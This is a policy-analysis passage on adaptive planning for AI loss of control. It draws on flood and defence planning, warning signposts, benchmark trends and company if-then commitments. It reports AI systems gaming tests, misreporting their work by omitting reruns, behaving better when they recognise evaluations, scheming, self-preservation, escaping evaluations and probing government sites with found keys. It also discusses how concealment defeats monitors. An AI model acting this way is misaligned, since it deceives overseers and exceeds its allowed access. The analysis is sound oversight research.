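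Revising the dates for raising flood walls also does not ensure that the walls are raised. The Environment Agency maintains only 12% of the estuary's fixed defences, or 39% by length, and relies on other owners for the rest. An 1879 law lets it enforce repairs in London and recover the cost, but it has no express power to do so further out. Defences are deteriorating faster than expected, and the agency says that the main government grant will not pay for all the work.

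### The Dutch response to an early signal

The Dutch Delta Programme has a group of experts who look for early signs that its assumptions are failing. In the late 2010s, new research suggested that Antarctic ice might raise the sea much faster than the programme's scenarios allowed. The programme left its plan unchanged and commissioned more research, which began in 2019. Its first six-year review, in 2020, kept the main strategies.

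The signal came from models of the ice sheet. Tide gauges on the Dutch coast had shown nothing comparable, so a plan that relied only on measured sea level would not have prompted a response. Planners in London also revised their dates largely because of new projections and better estimates. An adaptive plan for AI would similarly need to let a research finding trigger a review, without waiting for an indicator to reach a threshold.

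Whether the Dutch chose well depends on what happens to the ice. Research costs little compared with rebuilding a coastline, and the country probably had time for it. The episode shows that the programme noticed a weak signal more clearly than it shows that the programme can act on a strong one.

### Munitions and the Pentagon

An air force has to stock weapons before it knows which targets it will face. *Defense Resource Planning Under Uncertainty* (Lempert, Warren et al., 2016) applied RDM to the mix of munitions that American aircraft carry, and found one strategy that was robust over a wide range of futures. RAND calls the work a "proof-of-concept demonstration" and concludes that RDM could help defence planners. A demonstration can show that analysts can do the calculation, but it does not commit anyone to buying different weapons or to changing the order when a signpost reaches a trigger.

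RAND's *Air Force Capability Development Planning* (Leftwich, Knopman et al., 2019) still recommended methods for deep uncertainty, judging them the most suitable way to plan the US Air Force's future capabilities. In 2022, Popper wrote that American national security still had no complete example of analytical support built around robust decisions. By then, assumption-based planning had existed for about thirty years and RDM for almost twenty.

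Popper offers some reasons for the slow progress. The armed services negotiate a set of approved scenarios, and then nobody wants to reopen it, because a new scenario might make some service's favourite programme look unnecessary. Governments set up foresight offices with much publicity and then neglect them, unless other departments come to want their work. Uncertainty also gets lost as advice moves up an organisation, because junior analysts know how weak the evidence is, but the summaries their superiors receive leave this out. With AI, a minister might be told "about five years" when analysts had estimated that losing control could take anything from six weeks to fifteen years.

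All of these obstacles could apply to AI, and none is a flaw in the mathematics. A government that wanted an RDM study of loss of control would need someone with the authority to reopen the list of futures after every department had approved it.

### Better decisions or better documents?

Most of the evidence that RDM improves decisions comes from the people who developed it. In their 2013 summary, Lempert and colleagues report that a large number of water agencies began using it after the Inland Empire study. This shows that water managers find RDM useful, but it could help them explain a plan to the public without making the plan any better. The fall from 120 failures to 25 in the Inland Empire study was simulated. In the Colorado basin, states that shared an RDM analysis still failed to agree on new rules.

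Few controlled comparisons exist. In one, published in 2017, Min Gong, Robert Lempert and other researchers asked participants to recommend a strategy for managing a fishery. Some used a tool that presented the future as scenarios, and others used one that presented a forecast. Those who saw scenarios chose robust strategies significantly more often, apparently because they paid more attention to the worst cases. This is good evidence that the way analysts present uncertainty changes what people choose. It doesn't show that officials with budgets and voters would choose the same way, or that they would be better off if they did.

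Real cases are hard to evaluate because each plan meets only one future. Suppose a robust plan scores 50 points more than a forecast-based plan in 30% of futures and 5 points less in the other 70%. On average it is well ahead:

0.3 × 50 − 0.7 × 5 = 11.5 points

Yet an evaluator who compared the two plans afterwards would find that the robust one had done worse in 70% of cases. With five independent cases, it would do worse in most of them 84% of the time, and in all of them 17% of the time. A short record can therefore make a good method look bad, and because consultants and agencies are more likely to publicise their successes than their failures, it can also make a bad method look good.

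This problem is worse for AI. Planners could learn from small failures of control that people contain, but no number of past cases can show how well a plan works against a permanent loss of control.

### Plans built around one kind of threat

Supporters of these methods can more easily point to the failures of narrow planning. The best known is Britain's focus on influenza. In July 2024 the first report of the UK Covid-19 Inquiry concluded that the country had prepared for the wrong pandemic. Britain's only pandemic strategy dated from 2011, concentrated on influenza and gave too little attention to preventing a disease from spreading. The government more or less abandoned the strategy when Covid-19 arrived.

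Influenza was a reasonable disease to worry about, and someone who weights futures by probability could fairly say that the planners' mistake was to treat the most likely threat as the only one. Planning for more diseases might not have been enough, though. The obvious addition was SARS, which broke out in 2002–03, but people with SARS mostly infected others after they fell ill, so a plan for both diseases could still have relied on finding people with symptoms.

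An RDM analyst would have varied the features of a disease, such as how deadly it is, how quickly it spreads and how many people pass it on without symptoms. The resulting scenarios would have included something like Covid-19 without anyone predicting it, but somebody would still have had to think of varying symptomless spread.

The American example shows that a longer list can be just as narrow. Twelve of the fifteen National Planning Scenarios involved terrorism, and the other three were an influenza pandemic, an earthquake and a hurricane. Mengesha and colleagues point out that these mid-2000s scenarios kept shaping the country's list of emergency capabilities long after the threats had changed. The emphasis on terrorism was understandable so soon after the attacks of 2001, but keeping it for years is the same habit Popper describes in the Pentagon.

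Britain has broadened its emergency planning since the pandemic. An official review recommended preparing for a wider range of scenarios and examining more closely how risks interact. According to Mengesha and colleagues, the government assessed all 23 of its emergency response capabilities in 2026 and, for the first time, had a red team challenge the results. Its risk register still classifies AI as a chronic risk, or long-term pressure, rather than a possible emergency.

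These failures are a strong argument against planning around one threat or one old list. They are weaker evidence for any particular replacement, because probability-weighting, capability-based planning and a larger set of written scenarios would all have improved on a plan for influenza alone.

### What flood planners have that AI planners lack

Flood planners can disagree about emissions and still agree on much of the physics. Water expands as it warms, melting land ice raises the sea further, and engineers can calculate how high a wall must be to stop a given tide. AI planners have no comparable model of how growing capabilities lead to a loss of control. Diplomacy has the same problem, and Popper suggests that analysts there ask experts to write down what they think causes what, then test plans against each expert's version. Doing the same for AI would bring disagreements into the open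 and take far fewer resources than building a simulation, but it would not show whose version is right.

The record for AI is also much shorter. Southend's tide data go back to 1911, and it still took decades of readings to show that sea-level rise was speeding up. The Environment Agency found that 93% of the river flows it analysed had increased over thirty years, but it could not tell whether the cause was a lasting change or natural variation. The trend in how long AI agents can work unaided goes back only to 2019, and it measures what the systems can do, not whether people can control them.

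Speed matters even more. The Environment Agency checks its indicators every five years and reviews the whole plan every ten. It published its ten-year monitoring results in February 2021 and the revised plan 26 months later. The table compares how far the sea would rise over intervals like these with how much an AI indicator would grow if it kept doubling at the rates used earlier.

| Interval | Sea, at 3.6 mm a year | AI indicator, doubling every 7 months | AI indicator, doubling every 4 months |
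|---|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 2 mm | 1.8 times | 2.8 times |
| 26 months | 8 mm | 13 times | 91 times |
| 5 years | 18 mm | 380 times | 33,000 times |

The Thames planners lost almost nothing by taking 26 months, but an AI plan that took as long would be obsolete before it was published. Governments could review AI indicators every month, since adaptive pathways do not require a five-year gap between reviews. The stages that follow a review, such as consulting the public, assessing costs and passing laws, are much harder to speed up, and they took up most of the 26 months.

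AI companies and some AI systems could also change their behaviour in response to monitoring, which the sea cannot do. The companies would know which results trigger restrictions, and some systems can recognise a test. One of the Thames signposts already has a mild version of this problem. The number of barrier closures depends partly on the agency's choices, and the agency plans to stop using the barrier against river floods in west London by 2035, partly to stay below the limit of 50. This is sensible because fewer closures preserve the machinery, but the count will fall without any change in the sea. Similarly, if an AI company's record of safety incidents were a signpost, a fall could mean that its systems had become safer or that it had changed what it recorded.

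Defence planners are used to opponents who hide things and adapt. Popper recommends treating any policy in such a setting as an experiment, and building in ways to observe its effects and correct course. This is better advice for AI than anything in the Thames plan. Defence planning resembles AI more than climate planning does, but it is also the field where the evidence consists mostly of demonstrations and recommendations.

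One practical warning from the Thames plan does apply to AI. Engineers with long experience of building flood walls had to double or triple their estimate of how long the walls take to plan. No government has set up most of the measures proposed for AI, so estimates of their lead times could easily be as wrong. In the invented pathway map for AI, a government had to start work on stronger oversight when the index reached 6, assuming the work took 12 months and the index doubled every seven months. By the warning-time formula, it would have to start at about 2 if the work took 24 months, and below 0.6 if it took 36.

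### When the sea rises too fast

The nearest climate case to a fast loss of control is the rapid collapse of Antarctic ice. In a study described in Xinhua's *Half million more people in Britain could face flooding risks this century* (2026), Britain's Met Office and the University of Bristol project that the sea around Britain will rise by 0.4 to 0.6 metres by 2100 and 1.2 to 1.8 metres by 2300. In their "reasonable worst-case scenario", which allows for unstable ice sheets, the rise could exceed 15 metres by 2300, which is 50 millimetres a year if spread evenly over three centuries.

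The Thames thresholds are about half a metre apart, so we can calculate how long each round of defences would last. The final column below shows a thirty-year lead time divided by that lifespan. When the result is above 1, planners must start on the next measure before they need the previous one.

| Sea-level rise per year | Each half-metre lasts | Lead time ÷ lifespan |
|---|---|---|
| 3.6 mm, the average for 1990–2018 | 139 years | 0.2 |
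| 10 mm | 50 years | 0.6 |
| 20 mm | 25 years | 1.2 |
| 50 mm | 10 years | 3 |

If the sea rose 3.6 millimetres a year, London could use one set of defences for a century before starting on the next, but at 50 millimetres a year it would have to work on three sets at once. Ice loss would not be steady, so some defences would need replacing even sooner.

Marjolijn Haasnoot and several colleagues studied this problem for the Netherlands in 2020. They found that with rapid Antarctic ice loss, the country might need up to twenty times as much sand to maintain its coast by 2100 as it uses now. Storm surge barriers would close increasingly often until they stayed shut permanently. Each investment would last much less time, so planners would have to act more often or take larger steps. They would also have to choose while the rate of rise was still very uncertain, and could easily spend far too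 much or too little.

The invented AI map has the same difficulty. Stronger oversight takes 12 months to set up and is enough for one doubling of the index. The ratio of setup time to the time the measure stays sufficient is therefore 1.7 if the index doubles every seven months. If it doubles every four months, the ratio is 3, the same as for London with the sea rising by 50 millimetres a year. The climate record is little reassurance at that ratio, because neither the Thames plan nor the Delta Programme has had to operate anywhere near it.

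AI planners do have the advantage, mentioned earlier, that limits on AI-run research could slow the index itself, but only if rival companies and countries observed them too. A government would need to stretch the doubling time beyond 12 months to see one 12-month measure working before it had to start on the next.

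## Whether warning signs would come early enough

Without a single index like the one in the invented pathway map, officials would have to rely on a mix of proposed signposts for how AI systems behave and what they can do.

### Signposts for misbehaviour

Intelligence agencies watch for attacks with a method called indications and warning. Analysts work out what an enemy would probably do before attacking, such as massing troops near a border, and then look for it. *AI Loss of Control Risk* (Tkeshelashvili, Verma and Kelly, 2026), written for IST, applies the method to AI and proposes seven indicators.

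| Indicator | What to look for in an AI system |
|---|---|
| Scheming | It covertly pursues other goals while appearing to follow its operators' |
| Manipulation | It exploits vulnerable users, or works with other AI systems to get round human control |
| Deception | It gives people false beliefs, by misstatement or omission |
| Self-preserving behaviour | It avoids shutdown, correction or replacement |
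| Unauthorised resource acquisition | It obtains access, permissions or human help beyond its limits |
| Goal misgeneralisation | It competently pursues a goal that suited its training but is wrong in a new situation |
| Model and behaviour drift | Its safe behaviour gradually degrades in use |

By February 2026, Tkeshelashvili and colleagues had found documented cases of all seven behaviours. A signpost that recorded only whether a behaviour had ever occurred would now be useless. IST's warning levels depend on where and how often the behaviours occur. At level 1, researchers see them only in experiments. Level 2 includes isolated incidents in ordinary use, and level 3 means a consistent pattern across several uses. Level 4 involves widespread incidents, three or more indicators in a single case, evidence of deliberate concealment, and measurable harm. At level 5, the controls have broken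 down and attempts at correction fail.

The levels have no numerical thresholds, so two careful analysts could disagree about whether incidents are isolated or widespread. Counting incidents can also mislead. If AI use grows tenfold next year and systems misbehave at the same rate per task, there will be ten times as many incidents, and the level may rise even though the systems are no harder to control. A rate, such as incidents per million tasks, would avoid this problem, but companies would have to publish how many tasks their systems perform.

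A more serious problem is that level 4 involves concealment. A system that hid its behaviour well would leave little evidence that it was hiding anything, and analysts might still be reporting level 2 in the case they most need to detect.

The list also leaves out most of the slow route to loss of control. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues think this route is the most likely, and they describe people ceding their agency to AI bit by bit. But all seven indicators concern what an AI system does, so none would show that a ministry had stopped questioning its AI adviser.

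### Signposts for capability

In *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, RAND's researchers suggest watching five areas, each linked to a question that divides forecasters.

| Area | What to monitor | Question it bears on |
|---|---|---|
| Fluid intelligence | Scores on reasoning tests that memorised answers cannot solve | Are current methods enough for general intelligence? |
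| Research automation | Share of AI research and engineering that AI does | Could AI development speed itself up? |
| Economic utility | Productivity, and how deeply firms adopt AI | How long after a capability appears does the economy change? |
| Computing investment | Cost of training runs, and whether larger ones still bring gains | Are returns diminishing? |
| Sensitive capabilities | Results of national security evaluations | When does knowledge become the ability to act? |

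Haasnoot and colleagues would class most of these as outside conditions, like sea level. IST's indicators are closer to flood damage, because they show that problems are already getting past the safeguards. Capability readings should give earlier warning, but a system can become more capable without people losing control of it.

RAND's researchers recommend explicit triggers for reassessing plans, such as AI systems completing several-week software projects on their own or substantially automating more than half of AI research. But in the same report they caution against treating indicators as "trip wires" that set off a response automatically. They argue that thresholds are hard to specify in advance, that people dispute them when the time comes, and that the right response depends on circumstances nobody can fully foresee.

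The two pieces of advice are compatible if a trigger starts a review to decide the response. But a three-month review would use up a quarter of a 12-month warning, and the adaptive planners wanted officials to discuss the response beforehand. A reasonable compromise would be to make small, reversible steps such as extra testing automatic and keep the review for major ones.

RAND's own indicator table also went out of date quickly. It lists leading models as well below expert level on ARC-AGI-2, a test of unfamiliar visual puzzles, but an earlier chapter lists scores from 20 February 2026 of roughly 85% for Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think and 70% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6.

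### How fast the readings move

That test's successor, ARC-AGI-3, went from nearly unsolved to largely solved within a year. When the ARC Prize Foundation launched it in March 2026, people could solve all its game-like environments, while leading models scored under 1%. In November, according to ARC Prize results that Mowshowitz quotes, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 70.3% on the standard setup and 100% on a setup adapted for OpenAI's models.

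On the standard setup, the best score therefore rose at least seventyfold in eight months. A seventyfold rise is about 6.1 doublings (log₂ 70), or one every 1.3 months on average. At that rate, a trigger set at a quarter of the November score would have given less than three months of warning. Officials who checked once a year could have seen almost no ability at one check and a nearly solved test at the next.

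The choice of setup matters too, since a trigger at 80% would have fired on the adapted setup but not on the standard one. Planners who want comparable results should fix the setup in advance, but those worried about danger should also track the best result anyone can get, which is closer to what a determined user could do.

Models have also improved quickly outside ARC-AGI-3. Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that in six months the best models went from struggling with the strategy game Slay the Spire to winning over 90% of runs at its base difficulty.

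None of this means that danger grew at the same speed. The essay *general capability and capabilities generally have no good y* argues that benchmark scores are ordinal: they can show that one model is better than another, but not by how much. A small rise in score could reflect a huge gain in ability, or the reverse. The warning-time formula needs an indicator whose doublings are meaningful, and the percentage of puzzles solved may not be one. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that Epoch AI tested six models on its own office work and none met its standard for an employee, including the two that led its capabilities index.

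### The length of tasks

Task length has a more natural unit. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI, estimates how long a skilled person would need for the tasks that a model completes in about half of its attempts. In January 2026 one of its researchers, Ajeya Cotra, predicted that the figure for software would reach about 24 hours by the end of the year. In early March she wrote in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) that this already looked much too low. The leading model in January had a figure of about five hours, and a model released two and a half months after that one reached about 12 hours.

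The 95% confidence interval for the newer model was 5.3 to 66 hours, because METR had too few long tasks to tell strong models apart. The top of that interval is about 12 times the bottom, or 3.6 doublings. If task length doubles every four months, this uncertainty could change the warning time by about 15 months, and if it doubles every seven months, by about 25.

RAND's trigger is projects lasting several weeks, and two working weeks are 80 hours. The model was about a third of a doubling short of 80 hours at the top of the interval and almost four doublings short at the bottom, so officials could not have told whether the trigger was weeks or more than a year away.

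METR has since added harder tasks. In November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) found in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the capabilities that matter for AI research were also getting harder to measure. METR's update includes more open-ended work, on which the models did worse. For example, the models had to design new AI evaluations, and METR's staff considered none of them useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

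Some critics think the whole series overstates AI's abilities. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares estimates based on METR's data with figures from OpenAI and Google on AI use inside those companies. The estimated length of tasks that AI completes 80% of the time was 33 times OpenAI's figure and 41 times Google's. The estimates are partly extrapolations from another index, so the gap may not be a fair measure of METR's tests. But it amounts to about five doublings, so officials who set a trigger using one series and then read the other could act 20 months too early or too late, even at the faster doubling rate.

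### Has AI automated half of AI research?

RAND's researchers consider the automation of AI research the most relevant leading indicator of rapid gains in capability. Whether automation has reached their 50% trigger depends on how it is measured. An AI that wrote all the code but chose none of the experiments might account for 80% of the work by tasks, 50% by hours and very little by importance. *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D* (Ho, 2026) proposes a new way to track this automation, named after the US database that lists what each occupation involves.

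*Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, autumn 2026) describes an Epoch AI experiment that tested whether a model could invent a training technique as good as one in a recent paper it had never seen. The researchers gave two models 3,000 hours each on AI chips, without internet access. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the gain from the human method, after an adjustment for how much its technique slowed training, and apparently did so by copying older methods. Anthropic's Fable 5 achieved no real improvement. Owen and Bye conclude that AI is far from automating AI research, and they plan to repeat the experiment to get early signs of change.

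This test will be hard to repeat. Newer models had probably seen the paper during training, which would partly explain their higher scores. A paper stops working as a test once models have learned about it, and researchers then need another that is equally hard, or they can't compare scores over time.

METR spent 11 weeks investigating Anthropic and published *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). According to Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026), METR found that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before, and tentatively attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to AI. The estimated acceleration ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how the researchers analysed the benchmarks, and fell to 1.4 times when they included other companies' models.

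That range decides whether RAND's trigger has fired. Progress also depends on computing power, so Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, calculates that doubling it would require AI to speed up researchers' work by four to nine times, and perhaps ten by now. If AI does a share *a* of the work instantly and people do the rest at their old speed, then

speed-up = 1 / (1 − *a*)

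If AI does half the work, the speed only doubles. A fourfold speed-up means AI does 75% of the work, and a tenfold speed-up means it does 90%. So AI passed RAND's 50% mark some time ago on Cotra's reading, but it probably had not if the bottom of METR's range is right.

Both findings could be right, because AI can make researchers much faster even if it can't invent methods on its own. But a planner who chose Epoch AI's experiment as the signpost would be waiting, while one who chose METR's estimate might already be acting.

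The Anthropic case also gives a rough idea of how long recognition takes. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the models of 15 July was low, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. METR published the review on 5 November, 16 weeks later. An indicator that doubles every four months would have almost doubled in that time. Outsiders still cannot fully check METR's judgement, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. The company said it was protecting information that could help other developers.

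### When a system recognises the test

An AI system can also distort the measurements used to judge it. In Epoch AI's experiment, both models repeated nearly identical training runs, so a useless method could look better by luck. GPT-5.6 Sol's write-up left out the reruns, and Fable 5's mentioned them only in passing. Owen and Bye could not tell how deliberate this was. Either way, somebody had to check every result, and planners should not use a model's account of its own work as a signpost.

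Behavioural tests have a related weakness, because a system that recognises a test may behave better than it otherwise would. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) gave two Anthropic models a task they could cheat on, with and without a line saying the task was part of a benchmark measuring behaviour.

| Model | Cheated without the line | Cheated with the line |
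|---|---|---|
| Fable 5.1 | 57% | 53% |
| Fable 5.2 | 34% | 7% |

Cheating fell by about 40% from one model to the next without the line and by 87% with it. An official who saw only the announced tests would think the newer model had improved far more than it had. Fable 5.2's cheating rate in the announced test was about a fifth of its rate in the unannounced one, a gap of 2.3 doublings. If cheating were doubling every four months, a signpost that understated it this much would trigger about nine months late. The experiment took a couple of days and these figures come from a single task, so peralice calls the result very tentative.

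*Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports Anthropic's finding that in 43% of its audit transcripts for Mythos 5.2, the model treated the situation as a test and let that affect a real choice. The figure for three earlier models was 32% to 36%. cheema objects that Anthropic hardly estimates how this awareness changes the model's behaviour. A planner would need that estimate to correct the audit results.

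Experts can disagree about the same results for this reason. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, disagree about why newer models behaved better than Mythos 5 in similar tests. The newer models could be better trained or better at recognising tests. Either could improve the results, so this signpost cannot show which explanation is right.

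*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues at AISI, 2026) recommends counting harmful behaviour as important evidence even when a model seems to believe that it is in a simulation. Planners can therefore treat harmful behaviour in such tests as a warning sign, but they should be slower to withdraw a warning because a model behaved well in them.

The alternative is to watch systems while they work. Rein (2026), in *AI systems could cover up misbehavior*, is somewhat reassured that the recent incidents left plenty of evidence in logs and in the models' written reasoning. It is doubtful how long that will last. AISI tracks monitorability, which *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) defines as the extent to which monitors can catch a system misbehaving. In May 2026 the institute described how oversight was likely to erode. By December,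 Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026), in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, had found that many of the properties monitorability depends on were weakening, some faster than they had expected.

Monitorability could itself be a signpost. If monitors catch less of the misbehaviour that researchers plant to test them, officials should trust all behavioural evidence less, including evidence that seems reassuring.

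### False alarms and missed alarms

A signpost can give a false alarm or miss a real problem. Because real problems are rare, even a fairly good signpost can produce more false alarms than true ones.

Imagine 1,000 possible years. In 50 of them, people really begin to lose control of AI. A signpost fires in 80% of those 50 and, by mistake, in 10% of the other 950. It therefore gives 40 real alarms, misses 10 cases and gives 95 false alarms. When it fires, the chance that the trouble is real is

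40 / (40 + 95) ≈ 30%

Officials could still be right to respond, because a response is worth making on average if it costs less than 30% of the harm it would prevent in a real case. Extra inspections easily meet that test, and a short halt may too. A long halt is harder to justify unless the harm would be enormous, as its supporters would argue.

More signposts of the same quality can help. The table assumes that their errors are independent.

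| Rule for sounding the alarm | Real cases caught, of 50 | False alarms, of 950 | Chance that an alarm is real |
|---|---|---|---|
| One signpost fires | 40 | 95 | 30% |
| Either of two fires | 48 | 181 | 21% |
| Both of two fire | 32 | 10 | 77% |
| At least two of three fire | 45 | 27 | 63% |

Requiring two out of three signposts beats relying on a single one on both counts. But if the ten missed cases are the ones in which an AI system hides its behaviour from all three signposts at once, the two-out-of-three rule misses the same ten. Each signpost still catches 80% of real cases, but all three catch the same 40. Adding more signposts that miss the same cases would not help.

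### Abrupt loss and slow drift

Suppose people lose control of an AI over six weeks, and one indicator would show this clearly from the first day. If officials check the indicator every three months, there is only a 46% chance that they will check it during those six weeks (6 weeks out of 13). If they check it every month, they will first see the problem after about two weeks on average. That leaves about four weeks to respond, which might be enough for a shutdown procedure that has already been tested.

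Those assumptions are generous, because a system that concealed its aims until it was ready to act might never trigger the signpost, and the change might begin in a model that outsiders have not tested. Even METR, which had far better access than most, did not have unrestricted access to Anthropic's unreleased models, as Lorica notes.

Slow drift produces plenty of readings, but officials can explain away each one. Suppose labour's share of national income starts to fall by half a percentage point a year, while ordinary ups and downs move each year's figure by about a point. Statisticians would need about six yearly readings before the trend was twice its standard error, a common standard for taking it seriously. If the share fell by a quarter of a point a year, they would need about ten. In either case, the share would have fallen by only two or three points by then, and economists could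 reasonably blame trade, an ageing population or a recession.

A rule triggered by a big fall from one year to the next would react to the noise and miss the trend. Officials would do better to measure the total fall from a fixed starting year and agree on the size, say five points, that starts a response. At half a point a year, that takes ten years. That would be soon enough if voters and workers still had the leverage to reverse the change, but Kulveit and colleagues expect them to lose it as the change proceeds.

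One set of signposts is therefore unlikely to work for both abrupt loss of control and slow drift. Planners need frequent readings from inside the companies to detect abrupt loss, and consistent records kept for decades to detect slow drift.

### How adaptive planners can reply

Adaptive planners have always had to work with poor signposts, and an obvious remedy is to set triggers earlier. For example, officials could judge a model's capability by the top of the confidence interval instead of the middle. In March 2026, they would then have treated the leading model as capable of 66-hour tasks and RAND's trigger as almost reached.

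Earlier triggers bring more false alarms. If the signpost in the 1,000 imagined years were set to fire earlier, it might catch 90% of the real cases instead of 80%, but give false alarms in 25% of the other years instead of 10%. It would then catch 45 of the 50 real cases and give about 238 false alarms, so only 16% of its alarms would be real. That may be acceptable for a trigger that starts research and preparation, the response Haasnoot and colleagues suggest for weak signals, but it would be a poor basis for a halt.

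More frequent readings would also lead to more false alarms. RAND's researchers think annual assessments would be too slow if progress is fast, and want officials to follow several indicators in real time. But if each monthly reading had a 10% chance of a false alarm, 72% of quiet years would contain at least one (1 − 0.9¹²). Officials could wait for a second reading to confirm the first, but that would take another month.

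RAND's researchers also recommend combining several imperfect signals, which is good advice if the signals fail for different reasons. Ten behavioural tests are little more useful than one if the model can recognise them all as tests. Adding measurements that do not depend on how a model behaves when it thinks it is being watched would help more. The researchers rate trends in computing power among the most robust signals, and a model's good behaviour in tests does not affect the record of how many chips its developer bought. But computing power indicates only what a developer could train, not whether people can control the result.

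Another possibility is to measure how much faster people work with AI. METR's pilot study *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) randomly assigned participants to work with either Fable 5 or the older Opus 4.6 and gave them eight hours to make a training script run faster. Participants using Fable 5 took about 4.4 hours to match the eight-hour result of those using Opus 4.6, a speed-up of 1.8 times. Because the study measured the script's running time, the result does not rely on the model's description of its own work. But the pilot covers only one task, and it compares two models rather than AI with no AI.

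Some measures have to be taken before any warning sign appears. One is to protect the signposts, which is a shaping action in assumption-based planning. Rein argues that developers should treat the tools that record and display what AI systems do as critical to security, because a record is worthless if the system can tamper with it. Verma (2026) makes a similar case in *Containing AI Agents Is Not the Same as Controlling Them*, written for IST. After AI agents broke out of evaluations in summer 2026, companies moved quickly to lock systems down, but Verma thinks their ability to detect a loss of control has not kept up with what the systems can do.

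For an abrupt loss of control, the plan still consists mostly of measures taken beforehand, such as the tested shutdown. The less planners trust their signposts, the more restrictions they must add at the start, and the closer the adaptive plan comes to "strict limits now".

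## Whether anyone would act when a trigger is crossed

A plan built on signposts depends on someone acting when a signpost reaches its trigger, even if a company would lose its lead or a government would lose votes by doing so. The simulated managers in the Inland Empire study always acted. AI companies have been promising since 2023 to act when triggers are crossed, and their record so far is mixed.

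### If-then commitments

An if-then commitment is a promise to take a stated measure if an AI system reaches a stated capability or risk level. Such commitments are the closest thing to a trigger now in force for AI. The name comes from Karnofsky's *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024). Karnofsky, who is married to Anthropic's president, helped develop the idea in 2023.

The paper works through one example, an AI model that could advise a terrorist on making a chemical or biological weapon. Karnofsky calls the trigger a tripwire. Here it might be the ability to give someone with a college education but no special expertise more than a 10% chance of success, using about $50,000 and six months. If a model has that ability, the company may release it only in a form that reliably keeps even a determined user from getting such advice. It must also store the model where terrorists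 would be very unlikely to steal it. A company that cannot do both should not release the model or even keep it, which probably means pausing development once tests suggest the tripwire is near.

The ideal test would be to give novices the model and see whether they could make a weapon, but nobody can do that safely. Most companies use much easier tests, such as questions about biology. A model that does badly on those is probably far from the tripwire, but one that does well may or may not be close. Once models pass the easy tests, a company has to either pay for slower, more realistic studies or make a judgement call, usually while it has a product waiting to be released.

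Karnofsky saw the commitments as a compromise. People who expect dangerous capabilities soon would get safeguards soon, and people who doubt this would expect to pay for little more than testing. But he thought the approach suited sudden catastrophes better than harm that builds up through many small incidents, a limit that leaves out most of the slow route to loss of control.

By September 2024, three leading companies had published frameworks along these lines, and sixteen had said they would have one by a summit in France in 2025.

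| Company | Trigger in its framework | Response |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Risk still "high" or "critical" after safeguards | No release at "high"; no further development at "critical" |
| Anthropic | Capability thresholds, each linked to a safety level | Stricter security and safeguards, with a pause if they are not ready |
| Google DeepMind | "Critical capability levels" | Safeguards chosen case by case; the company may put release or development on hold |

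Karnofsky regarded voluntary promises as a trial stage. Outside auditors would follow within a year or two, and from about late 2026 governments might be able to write into law the promises that had worked. He warned that nobody should expect voluntary commitments to stop companies from racing towards large profits in the long run.

The paper also suggested an escape clause, under which a company could drop its commitments if a rival that ignored them was close to building a more capable model. The clause protects careful companies from losing to careless ones, but it also lets one defector release all the others. If five companies each have a 90% chance of keeping their commitments, independently of the others, the chance that all five do is only 59% (0.9⁵). In the other 41% of cases, at least one company breaks its commitments, and if it is close to building a more capable model, the clause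 allows the rest to drop theirs.

### Anthropic drops its promise to pause

In February 2026, Anthropic dropped its unilateral commitments to pause. The case for dropping them is much the same as the case for an escape clause, because a company that pauses alone may lose its lead to a less careful competitor. *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement by 1,386 employees of leading AI companies, says companies and countries are under intense pressure not to slow down alone. It asks the American government to support an international effort to build the tools for slowing down together.

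Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, still rejects stopping or pausing AI development, calling it "both infeasible and undesirable" in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026). He argues that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, that the benefits are great, and that companies can build it safely. He adds that Anthropic would stop if it ever came to believe otherwise. This is still a kind of if-then commitment, but the condition is now the company's own opinion, and no outsider can check whether it has been met.

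Critics have attacked both the decision and the reasoning. In November 2026, the Center for AI Safety organised a statement calling Anthropic "not a safe AI company", and the organisers cited the February decision. Amodei hopes other companies will copy Anthropic's safety practices in a "Race to the Top". Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, replies that the practices at that "top" are still far from adequate, and that Anthropic also draws its rivals into a race for superintelligence.

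The essay *retroactive if then commitments* suggests judging every company by the trigger a cautious person would have written in 2020. That trigger might well have been an AI that appears to deceive people or feigns good behaviour. Models have since done this or come close, so on this argument companies should pause now, as they would have promised to. However, a trigger written in 2020 might have been set too low, and adaptive planners recommend revising triggers as people learn. But a revision is easier to trust if it comes well before the trigger is near and if somebody outside the company has to approve it.

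### Two halts at OpenAI

Companies do sometimes stop developing their models. OpenAI did so in July 2026, after a cyberattack on the AI startup Hugging Face came to light, and halted training again in September. *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* (Condon, 2026) reports that the second halt came hours after OpenAI disclosed that its agents had behaved unexpectedly on federal websites during the summer. In one case, agents found developer keys for government data at the Department of Education, though they gathered only public information. OpenAI said it would resume only when it was confident it had additional safeguards, and that it expected to have to pause again.

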